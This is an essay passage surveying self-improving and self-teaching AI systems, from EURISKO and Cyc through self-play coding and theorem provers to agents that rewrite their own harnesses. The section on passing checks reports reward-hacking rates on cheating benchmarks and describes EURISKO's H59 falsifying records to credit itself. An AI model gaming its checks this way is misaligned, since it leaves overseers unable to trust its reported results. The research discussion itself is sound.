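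DreamCoder achieves a form of closure, since each function in its library can be used to build later ones. But closure makes the search grow very quickly. If a system starts with 100 concepts and combines them in pairs, it gets 10,000 results. Combining those in pairs gives 100 million, and a third round gives 10^16. The system therefore has to discard nearly everything it generates, and Haase thought it would eventually have to revise its rules for choosing what to keep.

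A program can keep producing concepts long after this stage fails, so the number of concepts is a poor measure of success. Better signs of failure are definitions that keep getting longer, a decline in the share of new concepts that prove useful, heuristics that work only once, and duplicate concepts. Many of EURISKO's new concepts were equivalent to ones it already had, and it needed a special procedure to detect the duplicates.

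### Lenat's turn to Cyc

Lenat drew a different conclusion from the same history. In 1979 he had already written that it was almost always better for a builder to take a few hours to enter a concept by hand than to let a program take much longer to discover it. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) argues that a program has to know a great deal about the world to perform complex tasks well, and that when it meets something unexpected, it should be able to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field.

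Cyc was supposed to make learning possible later. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat called the lack of a knowledge base like Cyc's the main bottleneck for programs that acquire knowledge automatically. By 1995, Lenat reported in *CYC*, the project had taken 100 person-years of work. It contained about a million handwritten statements about 100,000 general concepts, or roughly 40 statements per person per working day. But Cyc never became the self-extending learner that Lenat hoped for.

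Dietterich objected that AM had succeeded without any such knowledge. That objection is fair for arithmetic, where a program can test its ideas by calculating. It is less clearly fair for subjects where a program can't run its own experiments, and Lenat had already listed being able to run or simulate experiments as a condition for automated discovery.

### Fodor's argument

Lenat and Haase disagreed about what a program needs in order to form new concepts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that, in one sense, no learner can do it at all:

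1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against examples.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can already express it.
3. A correct hypothesis about what the concept applies to expresses the concept.
4. The learner could therefore express the concept before learning it.

Suppose someone is learning the invented word "flurg", which applies to anything green or square. The learner has to consider the hypothesis "green or square" at some point, and anyone who can do that can already think about flurgs. The learner only finds out that "flurg" is the word for them. Fodor concluded that learning can't increase what a mind is able to express, and that most of our basic concepts must be innate.

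In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey replied with evidence about how children learn numbers. Two-year-olds can often recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. If an experimenter asks for one toy, they may hand over one, but if asked for any other number they grab a handful. Some months later they understand "two" as well, and then "three". At around three and a half, they work out how counting gives the number of things in any set they can count.

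Carey argued that infants start with the ability to keep track of up to three or four individual objects and to roughly compare larger quantities. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Children first learn the counting words as a meaningless list, like a rhyme, and then notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. In Carey's view, the list serves as a placeholder for a concept they could not previously express.

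Fodor's supporters can reply that a child who notices this pattern must already be able to represent "next word" and "one more". Other critics pointed out that a child who knows only the first few number words has no evidence about the rest. For all the child knows, the words might start again from "one" after ten objects.

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman answered the second objection with a computer model in *Bootstrapping in a Language of Thought* (2012). The learner's hypotheses are small programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. The learner starts with tests for sets of one, two and three objects, some operations on sets, the list of counting words, and the ability to write programs that call themselves. The model favors shorter programs and applies an extra penalty to any that call themselves.

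With little data, the model learns "one", then "two", then "three", using a separate test for each. With more data, it switches to a program that works for every set within its counting list. If there is one object, the answer is "one". Otherwise, the program removes an object, finds the word for the remaining set, and moves to the next word on the list. Children go through the same stages and make a similar jump at the end. The model doesn't adopt a program in which the words start again after ten, because that program is longer and the data don't favour it.

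The model explains how a learner could choose the right concept, but it doesn't refute Fodor's argument. The learner could write the counting program from the start, in the sense that it had all the parts. Piantadosi and colleagues had also supplied recursion, as Schmidhuber had for OOPS.

Joshua Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi proposed a broader account in *The Child as Hacker* (2020). They compare a child to a programmer who keeps improving code, making it more accurate but also faster, simpler, more general or easier to extend. A child who adds 2 and 5 by counting all seven fingers may later start at five and count two more, which gives the same answer in fewer steps. Programmers also write new languages for particular subjects, and on this account children do something similar when they develop a new way of thinking about numbers or living things. The paper is a proposal for research and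 leaves open which procedures would produce all these improvements.

### Does universality answer Fodor?

Fodor's conclusion implies a serious limitation for a learner that starts with a weak language. He gave the example of a system that has "and", "or" and "not" but can't express "all". It can express that this swan is white and that swan is white, but however many swans it lists, it can't form the hypothesis that all swans are white. A system with a general-purpose language doesn't have this limitation for computable concepts, because it can already write a program for any of them.

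This accepts Fodor's argument but makes its conclusion much less important. If being able to express a concept counts as having it, then AM had the concept of prime numbers before it ran, along with every theorem-prover and chess program that anyone will ever write in Lisp. But a system can have a concept in this sense without being able to use it in practice. DreamCoder could express sorting before it learned anything, but it could find the program in a reasonable time only after it had built up its library.

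A system that uses a universal language still has two limits. First, it may not be able to propose every program in that language. AM's Lisp could express clock arithmetic, but CANONIZE could recognise only a few patterns in lists, so Fodor's argument applies to CANONIZE but not to Lisp. A builder could remove this limit by adding an exhaustive search, but the search would almost never finish in time to be useful.

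Second, a language can only describe the information that reaches the system. A program can't learn to recognise carburettors if nothing in its input depends on whether a carburettor is present. Even with suitable input, somebody or something has to connect the program's symbols with the world. In AM's case, Lenat did this when he called the lists of Ts "numbers". The name was reasonable, because the lists behaved like numbers when AM added or multiplied them, but the connection to everything else people know about numbers came from Lenat.

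### New constructions in AI mathematics

Later programs in AM's tradition learned to prove their conjectures as well as state them, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that their theorems have been confined to arithmetic and other elementary topics. Systems built on language models have gone much further. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions (specific objects with some desired property), some of them better than any known before. The search needs an evaluator to score each candidate, so the terms for describing a good one must exist beforehand, and the results are mostly new objects described in existing terms.

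The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is stronger evidence. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles with a solution that satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every attempt breaks nearly all of them. This means no efficient method can do so in every case unless P equals NP. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on October 6, 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction.

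Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether its ideas are new, so the best available evidence of novelty is an expert's judgement. Moshkovitz would probably recognise a variation on a known method. If she is right, AI systems can do more than rearrange the constructions in their training data.

This differs from AM's achievement. AM began without numbers, while a language model begins with most of the vocabulary of modern mathematics, and in this case people had also stated the problem. It's hard to find out whether such a model could have formed its basic concepts itself. Yudkowsky's test is to delete a concept and see whether the system forms it again, but for a language model that would mean removing nearly every trace of the concept from the training data.

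By Haase's standard, the new construction must also be useful in forming further ones. Mathematicians will be able to judge this by whether it shortens other proofs or leads to questions that were hard to ask before, but two months is too soon to tell. A frozen model can build on the construction only if the published proof is in its prompt. Otherwise, developers have to train a new model on the proof.

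## Setting problems and checking answers without a teacher

For the Unique Games Conjecture, people stated the problem and Lean could check the proof. A system that bootstraps without a teacher needs its own supply of problems slightly beyond what it can already do, and its own way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A programming language provides neither, so people supplied both for OOPS and DreamCoder.

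### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a system that sets its own problems. It searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, and accepts the pair only if:

1. the old solver can't do the new task;
2. the changed solver can;
3. the changed solver can still do every task accepted so far.

The search can work like Levin's, starting with pairs that have short descriptions and are quick to check. The system therefore keeps adding roughly the simplest problem it can't yet solve.

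A system that searches for a task and a solver together may make progress more often than one that searches for a solver alone, because it can pick an easy task, although the joint search looks harder. Its first task might be to copy its input to its output. Once the solver can copy any input, further copying tasks fail the first condition and the system has to find a different task. A task can also set limits on time and program size, so doing an old task faster counts as a new one. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum gain, to avoid an endless series of tiny improvements.

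Checking the third condition can take up most of the computing time. If the system has accepted 1,000 tasks and each takes a second to check, testing one change takes up to 17 minutes. If the solver is divided into parts and the system records which tasks depend on which part, a change that affects ten tasks takes only ten seconds to test. The search is biased towards such changes because they are quicker to check.

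These conditions ensure that every accepted task is new, but not that it is useful. The system could keep memorising arbitrary input-output pairs forever. Schmidhuber hoped that skills learned this way would later help with problems people set, as skills children learn through play seem to do. Anyone building such a system would have to test whether they help on held-out tasks.

### Absolute Zero

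Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model set coding tasks for itself, with a Python interpreter as the only judge. Each task is based on a program, an input and the resulting output, and there are three types:

- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** It sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces that output.
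- **Induction.** It sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tests the program on further examples.

When the model proposes a task, the interpreter runs the program to get the answer, so the model doesn't have to supply it. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice.

The model attempts each task several times to judge how hard it is. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the reward for proposing the task is 1 − s, except that tasks with no successes or no failures earn nothing. A task that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. The model also gets a reward for each correct answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

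Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For later proposals, they showed the model some of its earlier tasks and asked for something different. They then tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics, all written by people. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Coding, before | Coding, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
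|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the models practised only on code. But the models had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and some of the gain may come from using that knowledge better. The standard instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 37.0 in mathematics, about two points below the self-trained coder. The best comparable model trained on human-written mathematics problems scored 45.8.

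Training the model to set problems helped only a little. A different 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8 overall when trained both to set and to solve problems, and 45.4 when trained only to solve them. Leaving the earlier tasks out of the prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8, possibly because the new tasks were less varied.

### How long the gains last

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar system for longer. Their 4-billion-parameter model had to predict what Python programs print, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 71%. It learned quickly for the first 160 training steps, while it was still coming up with useful problems, then more slowly until about step 440, while it practised on old ones. After that it stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were suitable, mainly because so few were at the right difficulty.

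Pu and colleagues also removed the filter that rejects programs that crash or give inconsistent outputs. Accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions they tried, even when the interpreter graded the answers. With the filter, the model reached 67% even when it was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. In this setup, the quality of the problems mattered more than the source of the reward.

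A model can also stop learning from the problems it sets itself. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much reusable structure a model could extract from the tasks in a small rerun of the Absolute Zero setup. The amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has used up this structure, further training is much like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs.

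More varied problems can delay the decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) compares two methods of training a model on mathematics problems that it generates itself. With the earlier method, R-Zero, the model's average score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. With a method designed to keep the problems diverse, the score was still rising in the fifth round and reached 52.6. Five rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would continue.

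In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment in formal mathematics. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 problems to prove in Lean. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model wrote an easier related problem, and another copy tried to prove both. A third copy, the Guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity.

Without the Guide, the invented problems became long and convoluted, and over 80% of them ended up requiring a proof that at least one of several statements was true. With the Guide, the model kept improving for 200 rounds and eventually solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The comparison was unequal, because the smaller model had generated 6.3 million outputs by then, while four attempts at each problem come to about 13,000.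 But the result shows that a system can keep learning from invented problems for a long time if something keeps them relevant.

The system set its own exercises, but Bailey and colleagues still had to supply the target problems and decide what made a good exercise. To write the Guide's instructions, they read problems the system had invented in a long trial run and noted their flaws.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that a system can expand its set of proved theorems exponentially if theorems are sufficiently well connected to one another and the prover meets certain assumptions. The number of theorems doesn't measure their value, but the paper also proposes a way to favour diverse theorems over artificially complex ones.

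### Which checks to trust

A system can use several kinds of verifier. The table lists them roughly from most to least trustworthy.

| Verifier | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the axioms | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Tests | The program gives the right results in the cases tested | It may fail in other cases |
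| Simulator | The design works in the simulated world | The simulation leaves things out |
| Learned judge | A model trained to judge answers rates this one highly | The system may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes |
| Human judgement | A person finds the answer convincing | People are slow, disagree with one another and miss errors |

A proof checker can verify a proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, and removed about a third because a language model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. A mistranslation that makes a problem too easy may be more harmful, because the system can prove the easier statement and count the original problem as solved.

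Tests are less reliable because they cover only some cases. A program may pass them all and later give wrong results without any error message, as business software sometimes does.

A simulator can also limit what a system discovers. Lenat pointed out that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but could never find Einstein's.

Learned judges can handle questions that no test or simulation covers, but they are prone to exploitation, so Zhao and colleagues avoided them. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains the judge alongside the problem-setter and the solver so that all three can improve, though they may also go wrong together. Liu and colleagues note that some systems with learned judges benefit from periodic checks against known answers and may get worse quickly without them.

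The order of the last two is debatable. An expert who has time to study an answer may be more reliable than a learned judge, but can't check thousands of answers a day with the same care. People have to decide whether a theorem, a set of tests or a simulation represents the right goal, so the other verifiers depend on human judgement too.

Programming and formal mathematics suit learning without a teacher because a computer can check answers automatically, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product may take far longer. A system can therefore create hard problems with little computation by working in the easy direction. Absolute Zero does this when it runs a program and then sets the problem of finding an input that would produce the same output. Liu and colleagues suggest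 that the difference in difficulty is very small for correcting grammar, and that in healthcare checking an answer may be harder than proposing one.

### When most accepted tools are wrong

A test that rejects 95% of wrong programs sounds fairly reliable. Suppose a system writes 100,000 candidate tools, of which one in 1,000 is right, and that right tools always pass:

- 100 tools are right, and all 100 pass.
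- 99,900 are wrong, and 5% of them, or 4,995, pass.
- The system accepts 5,095 tools, and 4,995 of them, about 98%, are wrong.

The test has removed most of the wrong tools, but there were so many that those remaining still far outnumber the right ones. For 99% of accepted tools to be right, the test could pass only about one wrong tool in 100,000.

More tests help if they catch different errors. With a second independent test as good as the first, about 250 wrong tools would pass both, and 29% of the accepted tools would be right. With a third, about 12 wrong tools would pass all three, and 89% of the accepted tools would be right. But tests written by the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second and third tests would remove far fewer wrong tools.

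It also helps to start with a larger share of right candidates. If one candidate in ten is right, the original test accepts 10,000 right tools and 4,500 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted tools are right. A test that is nearly useless for blind search can therefore be adequate when a strong language model proposes the candidates.

Errors also accumulate as tools call other tools. If each tool has an 89% chance of being right, independently of the others, the five tools a program calls have only a 56% chance of all being right.

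### Passing the check without doing the job

The wrong tools so far have passed their checks by accident. A system that learns from a check can also get better at passing it without doing what the check is meant to test. This is known as reward hacking, which the US standards institute NIST describes as a model settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that includes reward hacking by AI agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates across 25 scenarios varied widely:

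| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, but still did so 11% of the time. The next-best model cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%. A builder can't assume that a low rate on either benchmark will carry over to a new task.

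Even a low rate of cheating matters when honest success is rare. Suppose an agent solves 10% of its tasks honestly and passes the check on another 4% by cheating. Cheating then accounts for 4 of every 14 accepted solutions, or 29%. If the system stores those solutions or trains on them, it may cheat more often later.

The clearest sign of this failure is a growing gap between the score the system earns and its accuracy on an independent check. Pu and colleagues measured this gap in a model rewarded for agreement among its own answers. When they let 5% of the invalid tasks through the filter, the gap in training rose from 16 to 44 percentage points, while accuracy on separate test problems barely changed. When they let 40% through, accuracy on the task the model was practising fell to 0.4%. Yet its average over a wider mix of problems was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level, so a builder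 watching only that average would have missed the drop.

A check is even less reliable if the system being checked can change the records the check uses. In EURISKO, the heuristic H59 reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by changing the records to credit itself with other heuristics' conjectures.

EURISKO's heuristics could change any safeguard Lenat added, so he found this kind of cheating hard to prevent until he protected some of the code.

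## Rewriting the builder: agents that edit their own code

EURISKO's edits to its own control loop always caused bugs. A system that rewrites its own code needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones before it depends on them. Researchers have tried both proving that a change will help and testing whether it does.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

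The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be mediocre, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The builders give the proof searcher axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory;
- the machine's own starting code;
- whatever the builders know about the environment;
- the utility function, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, allowing for the cost of computing.

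The searcher generates rewriting programs along with attempted proofs. It is looking for a proof that

expected utility if the machine runs the rewriting program now > expected utility if it leaves its code alone

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. It may even replace the utility function, provided the new one is better by the old one's standards.

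If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that making a rewrite now is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that waiting isn't worth it. The proof also covers the effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second system to improve the first, and a third to improve the second.

Some of these proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worth making without calculating the utility of either option.

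### Why proofs are rarely available

Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So however fast its computer is, the machine must ignore some good rewrites because it cannot prove they are good.

Search time is a more practical obstacle. The initial proof searcher uses a version of Levin's search to find programs that write proofs, so it has the same enormous constant factor.

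Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. To prove that a coding agent would benefit from a new tool, the builders would also need axioms that predict how its language model will respond to the tool on tasks it has never seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a test-running tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works with other setups, even though a tool for running tests seems bound to help.

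Schmidhuber did not simply test each rewrite because, when the goal is to maximise reward over a lifetime, properly testing one strategy takes the whole lifetime. Later systems avoid this problem by running copies of an agent on short, repeatable tasks, but they replace the real goal with a score on a sample of tasks.

### From proof to testing

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), an early system of this kind. STOP uses a program called an improver to improve other programs. It scores the improver by the quality of the solutions it produces, and uses the scores to update the improver itself.

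The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It starts with one agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a shell and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has a chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
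3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The strongest candidates do 200 in all.
4. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

These are the test sizes for SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and requests from Python projects. The researchers also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Each run produced 80 new agents. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent from each run.

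| Agent developed on | Tested on | Model during the test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |

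The best SWE-bench agent nearly matched the Polyglot agent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never seen. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent gaining only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

Selection also inflates scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. The system chose the best agent by its score on those 50 tasks, so some of that score was probably luck.

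The agents had learned to view files by line number and edit them more precisely. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The extra attempts use more computing power, which may account for part of the gain. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest agent, and made very little progress. In the full system, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

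### Improving the improver

Those two dips show that an agent's score is an imperfect guide to its value as a parent. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to measure that value directly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so this measure rates an agent by what its whole line achieves. This is closer to the Gödel machine's theorem, which also accounts for everything that follows from a rewrite, but the new system relies on estimates from tests.

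Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that it assumes an agent that gets better at its tasks will get better at modifying itself. That is plausible for coding, because an agent modifies itself by writing code. But an agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at editing its own code. The procedure each parent follows to decide on its next feature is also fixed, so the system can't improve it.

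In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one other system with an editable improvement procedure, Gödel Agent, which modifies its own code while running.

Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, although nobody had designed them for coding. They also improved on held-out tasks in predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and in designing rewards for training robots. The Darwin Gödel Machine did significantly worse in both unless the researchers customised it.

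The researchers then took hyperagents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The earlier experience helped, and when the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is the best evidence so far that a system can improve its own method of improvement and use it outside coding. The changes to that method included a memory that lasts from one round to the next and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

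A better method of improvement doesn't necessarily lead to accelerating progress. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, imagines an optimising compiler applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet show self-accelerating improvement. The models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents were all fixed.

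### Starting from 49 lines

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started with much less. The seed is a 49-line Python file with a short prompt, a shell tool and a loop. The loop sends the conversation to the model, runs any commands in the reply and adds their output to the conversation. It stops when the model replies without a command. The seed doesn't limit how long outputs can be or how long commands can run, and it can't shorten a long conversation or recover from errors.

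The same frozen model, running on the same harness, does two jobs:

1. As the solver, it attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks.
2. As the proposer, it reads the full records of those attempts and its own notes from earlier rounds, then edits the harness. It may change any file, add files or delete them.
3. A program outside the harness checks that the new version runs and doesn't exceed a limit on added lines. The limit falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth.

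The new version then runs the next round, including the next edit. Nothing checks whether it scores better than the old one.

The five benchmarks cover engineering work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1), tasks in simulated phone apps (GAIA2), questions about old US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA Pro), conversations with bank customers (τ³-Bench banking) and repairs to large software projects (SWE-Bench Pro). Xu ran the experiment with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash. The table gives average scores on held-out tasks from all five benchmarks. The professional harness is Codex for the OpenAI models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

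| Model | 49-line seed | Professional harness | After five rounds | Change from seed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 58.88 | 59.01 | +5.26 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 59.56 | 60.64 | +4.95 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 54.33 | 55.12 | +1.93 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 54.77 | 37.24 | −9.23 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

Sol's result is the average of three runs that scored within a point of one another. It is slightly higher than the score with Codex, but the difference is within the margin of error. Most runs took 9 to 14 hours, and runs with Sol cost between $203 and $650. At least on these tasks, then, a model can quickly and cheaply match a harness that engineers built.

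The gain was uneven across the five benchmarks. Sol rose by 18 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, which added 3.6 and 1.5 points to the overall average. The other three together lowered that average by 0.1 points.

### One fix behind most of the gain

Xu also tested one of Sol's final harnesses on five benchmarks that had played no part in those rounds.

| Benchmark | Seed | Codex | After five rounds | Contribution to the average gain |
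|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.00 | 93.00 | 90.00 | 11.20 |
| DeepSWE | 62.26 | 62.26 | 67.92 | 1.13 |
| APEX-Agents | 49.56 | 51.40 | 50.16 | 0.12 |
| Claw-Eval | 68.49 | 69.50 | 68.56 | 0.01 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.00 | 80.00 | 78.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 58.46 | 71.23 | 70.93 | 12.47 |

BrowseComp-Plus accounts for 11.2 points of the 12.47-point average gain, or about 90%. The other four benchmarks rose by 1.58 points on average, which is within the margin of error, so the average gain is not strong evidence that the improvements generalise.

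BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark of research questions about some 100,000 web pages stored as files. A broad search of these files can print tens of millions of characters. On 65 of the 100 tasks, the seed added all of this output to the conversation, so the next request exceeded the model's input limit and the run crashed. The new harness showed the model only part of any very long output, and the model then narrowed its searches. It answered 57 of those 65 questions correctly, which accounts for the whole gain on this benchmark.

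This improvement worked on tasks the proposer had never seen, but it fixes only one fault, which Xu's seed had and professional harnesses don't. How much it helps on another benchmark depends on how often the seed crashes there.

The same pattern appears in how Sol's runs ended. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome. Only a full score counts as a pass.

| Outcome | Original five benchmarks, seed | Original five, after five rounds | New five, seed | New five, after five rounds |
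|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 55.7 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 60.2 |
| Wrong answer | 33.5 | 36.9 | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| Error | 7.0 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| Out of time | 3.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

With Sol's harness, errors almost disappeared, but wrong answers did not decrease. A run that no longer crashes continues until it produces an answer, which may be wrong. On the original benchmarks, 6.8% of runs went from a wrong answer to a pass, but 6.9% went the other way.

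GLM-5.3 did better in this respect, as about 3.3 of its 5.3 points came from runs that had ended in wrong answers with the seed. The interval for that figure is 0.1 to 6.6, and there was only one run, so this is weak evidence that editing a harness can also improve a model's answers.

### What the models built

All four models added limits on output length and command run time within two rounds. They also added a way to shorten long conversations. Three added a check before finishing a task. The seed ended a task whenever the model replied without a command, even if the model hadn't delivered the answer.

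In one run, Sol turned this check into an independent review, in which the model reviews the finished work in a new conversation. On one Treasury question, the model found during review that a later bulletin had revised the figures, so it corrected the answer from 42,587 to 44,174 million euros. The review ran on every OfficeQA task, but Sol still scored about three points below the seed on them. In another run, Sol added a similar review and removed it a round later.

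The update prompt suggested skills, memory and subagents (extra copies of the model that take on part of a task), but none of these appeared in any final harness. Darwin and hyperagent systems keep many versions and develop several lines at once, and Xu suggests that doing the same might produce more variety.

Python is a general-purpose language, so the proposer could have written any harness, but the models converged on a few familiar repairs, most of which Codex and Claude Code already had. Although the proposer had almost no internet access, it probably knew these techniques from its training data. These repairs are therefore better evidence that a model can diagnose a fault and apply a known fix than that it can invent a new one.

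Most of the important changes also came early. In its first run, Sol added 262 lines in the first round, then 91, 54, 32 and 20. It stayed under the limit each time, so the limit alone doesn't explain the decline. This pattern looks more like Yampolskiy's compiler than compounding improvement. Xu did not test whether the edited harness made the model better at proposing changes, so there is no direct evidence either way.

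### Edits without a test

One bad repair made Luna's harness worse. In the first round, Luna added a procedure for shortening conversations that protected only the system prompt and the task description from deletion. When the procedure deleted information the model still needed, runs became longer. Luna attributed this to the model repeating useless attempts, and over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

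The procedure deleted users' requests from their conversations in 89 of 100 GAIA2 runs. The model kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out, and the share of all runs that ended this way rose from 5.6% to 30.6%. Each edit seemed to address a problem in the records, but the edits were making that problem worse.

Stronger models made similar mistakes. Xu gave Sol two more rounds on Claw-Eval, which includes tasks with images and video, and Sol's score on those tasks rose by 10.4 points. But in the last round, Sol added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent sent the user a message. One category of GAIA2 tasks requires further work after the first message, and Sol went from solving 8 of its 20 held-out tasks to solving none. Xu had included some old tasks in the batch to prevent this kind of loss, but none from that category.

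The models also neglected anything the score didn't measure, including cost, which the prompt had not mentioned. Two of Sol's three runs cost about three times as much as the other because their harnesses rewrote the earlier conversation before every call. The provider charges much less for text it has already processed, and the rewriting lost most of that discount.

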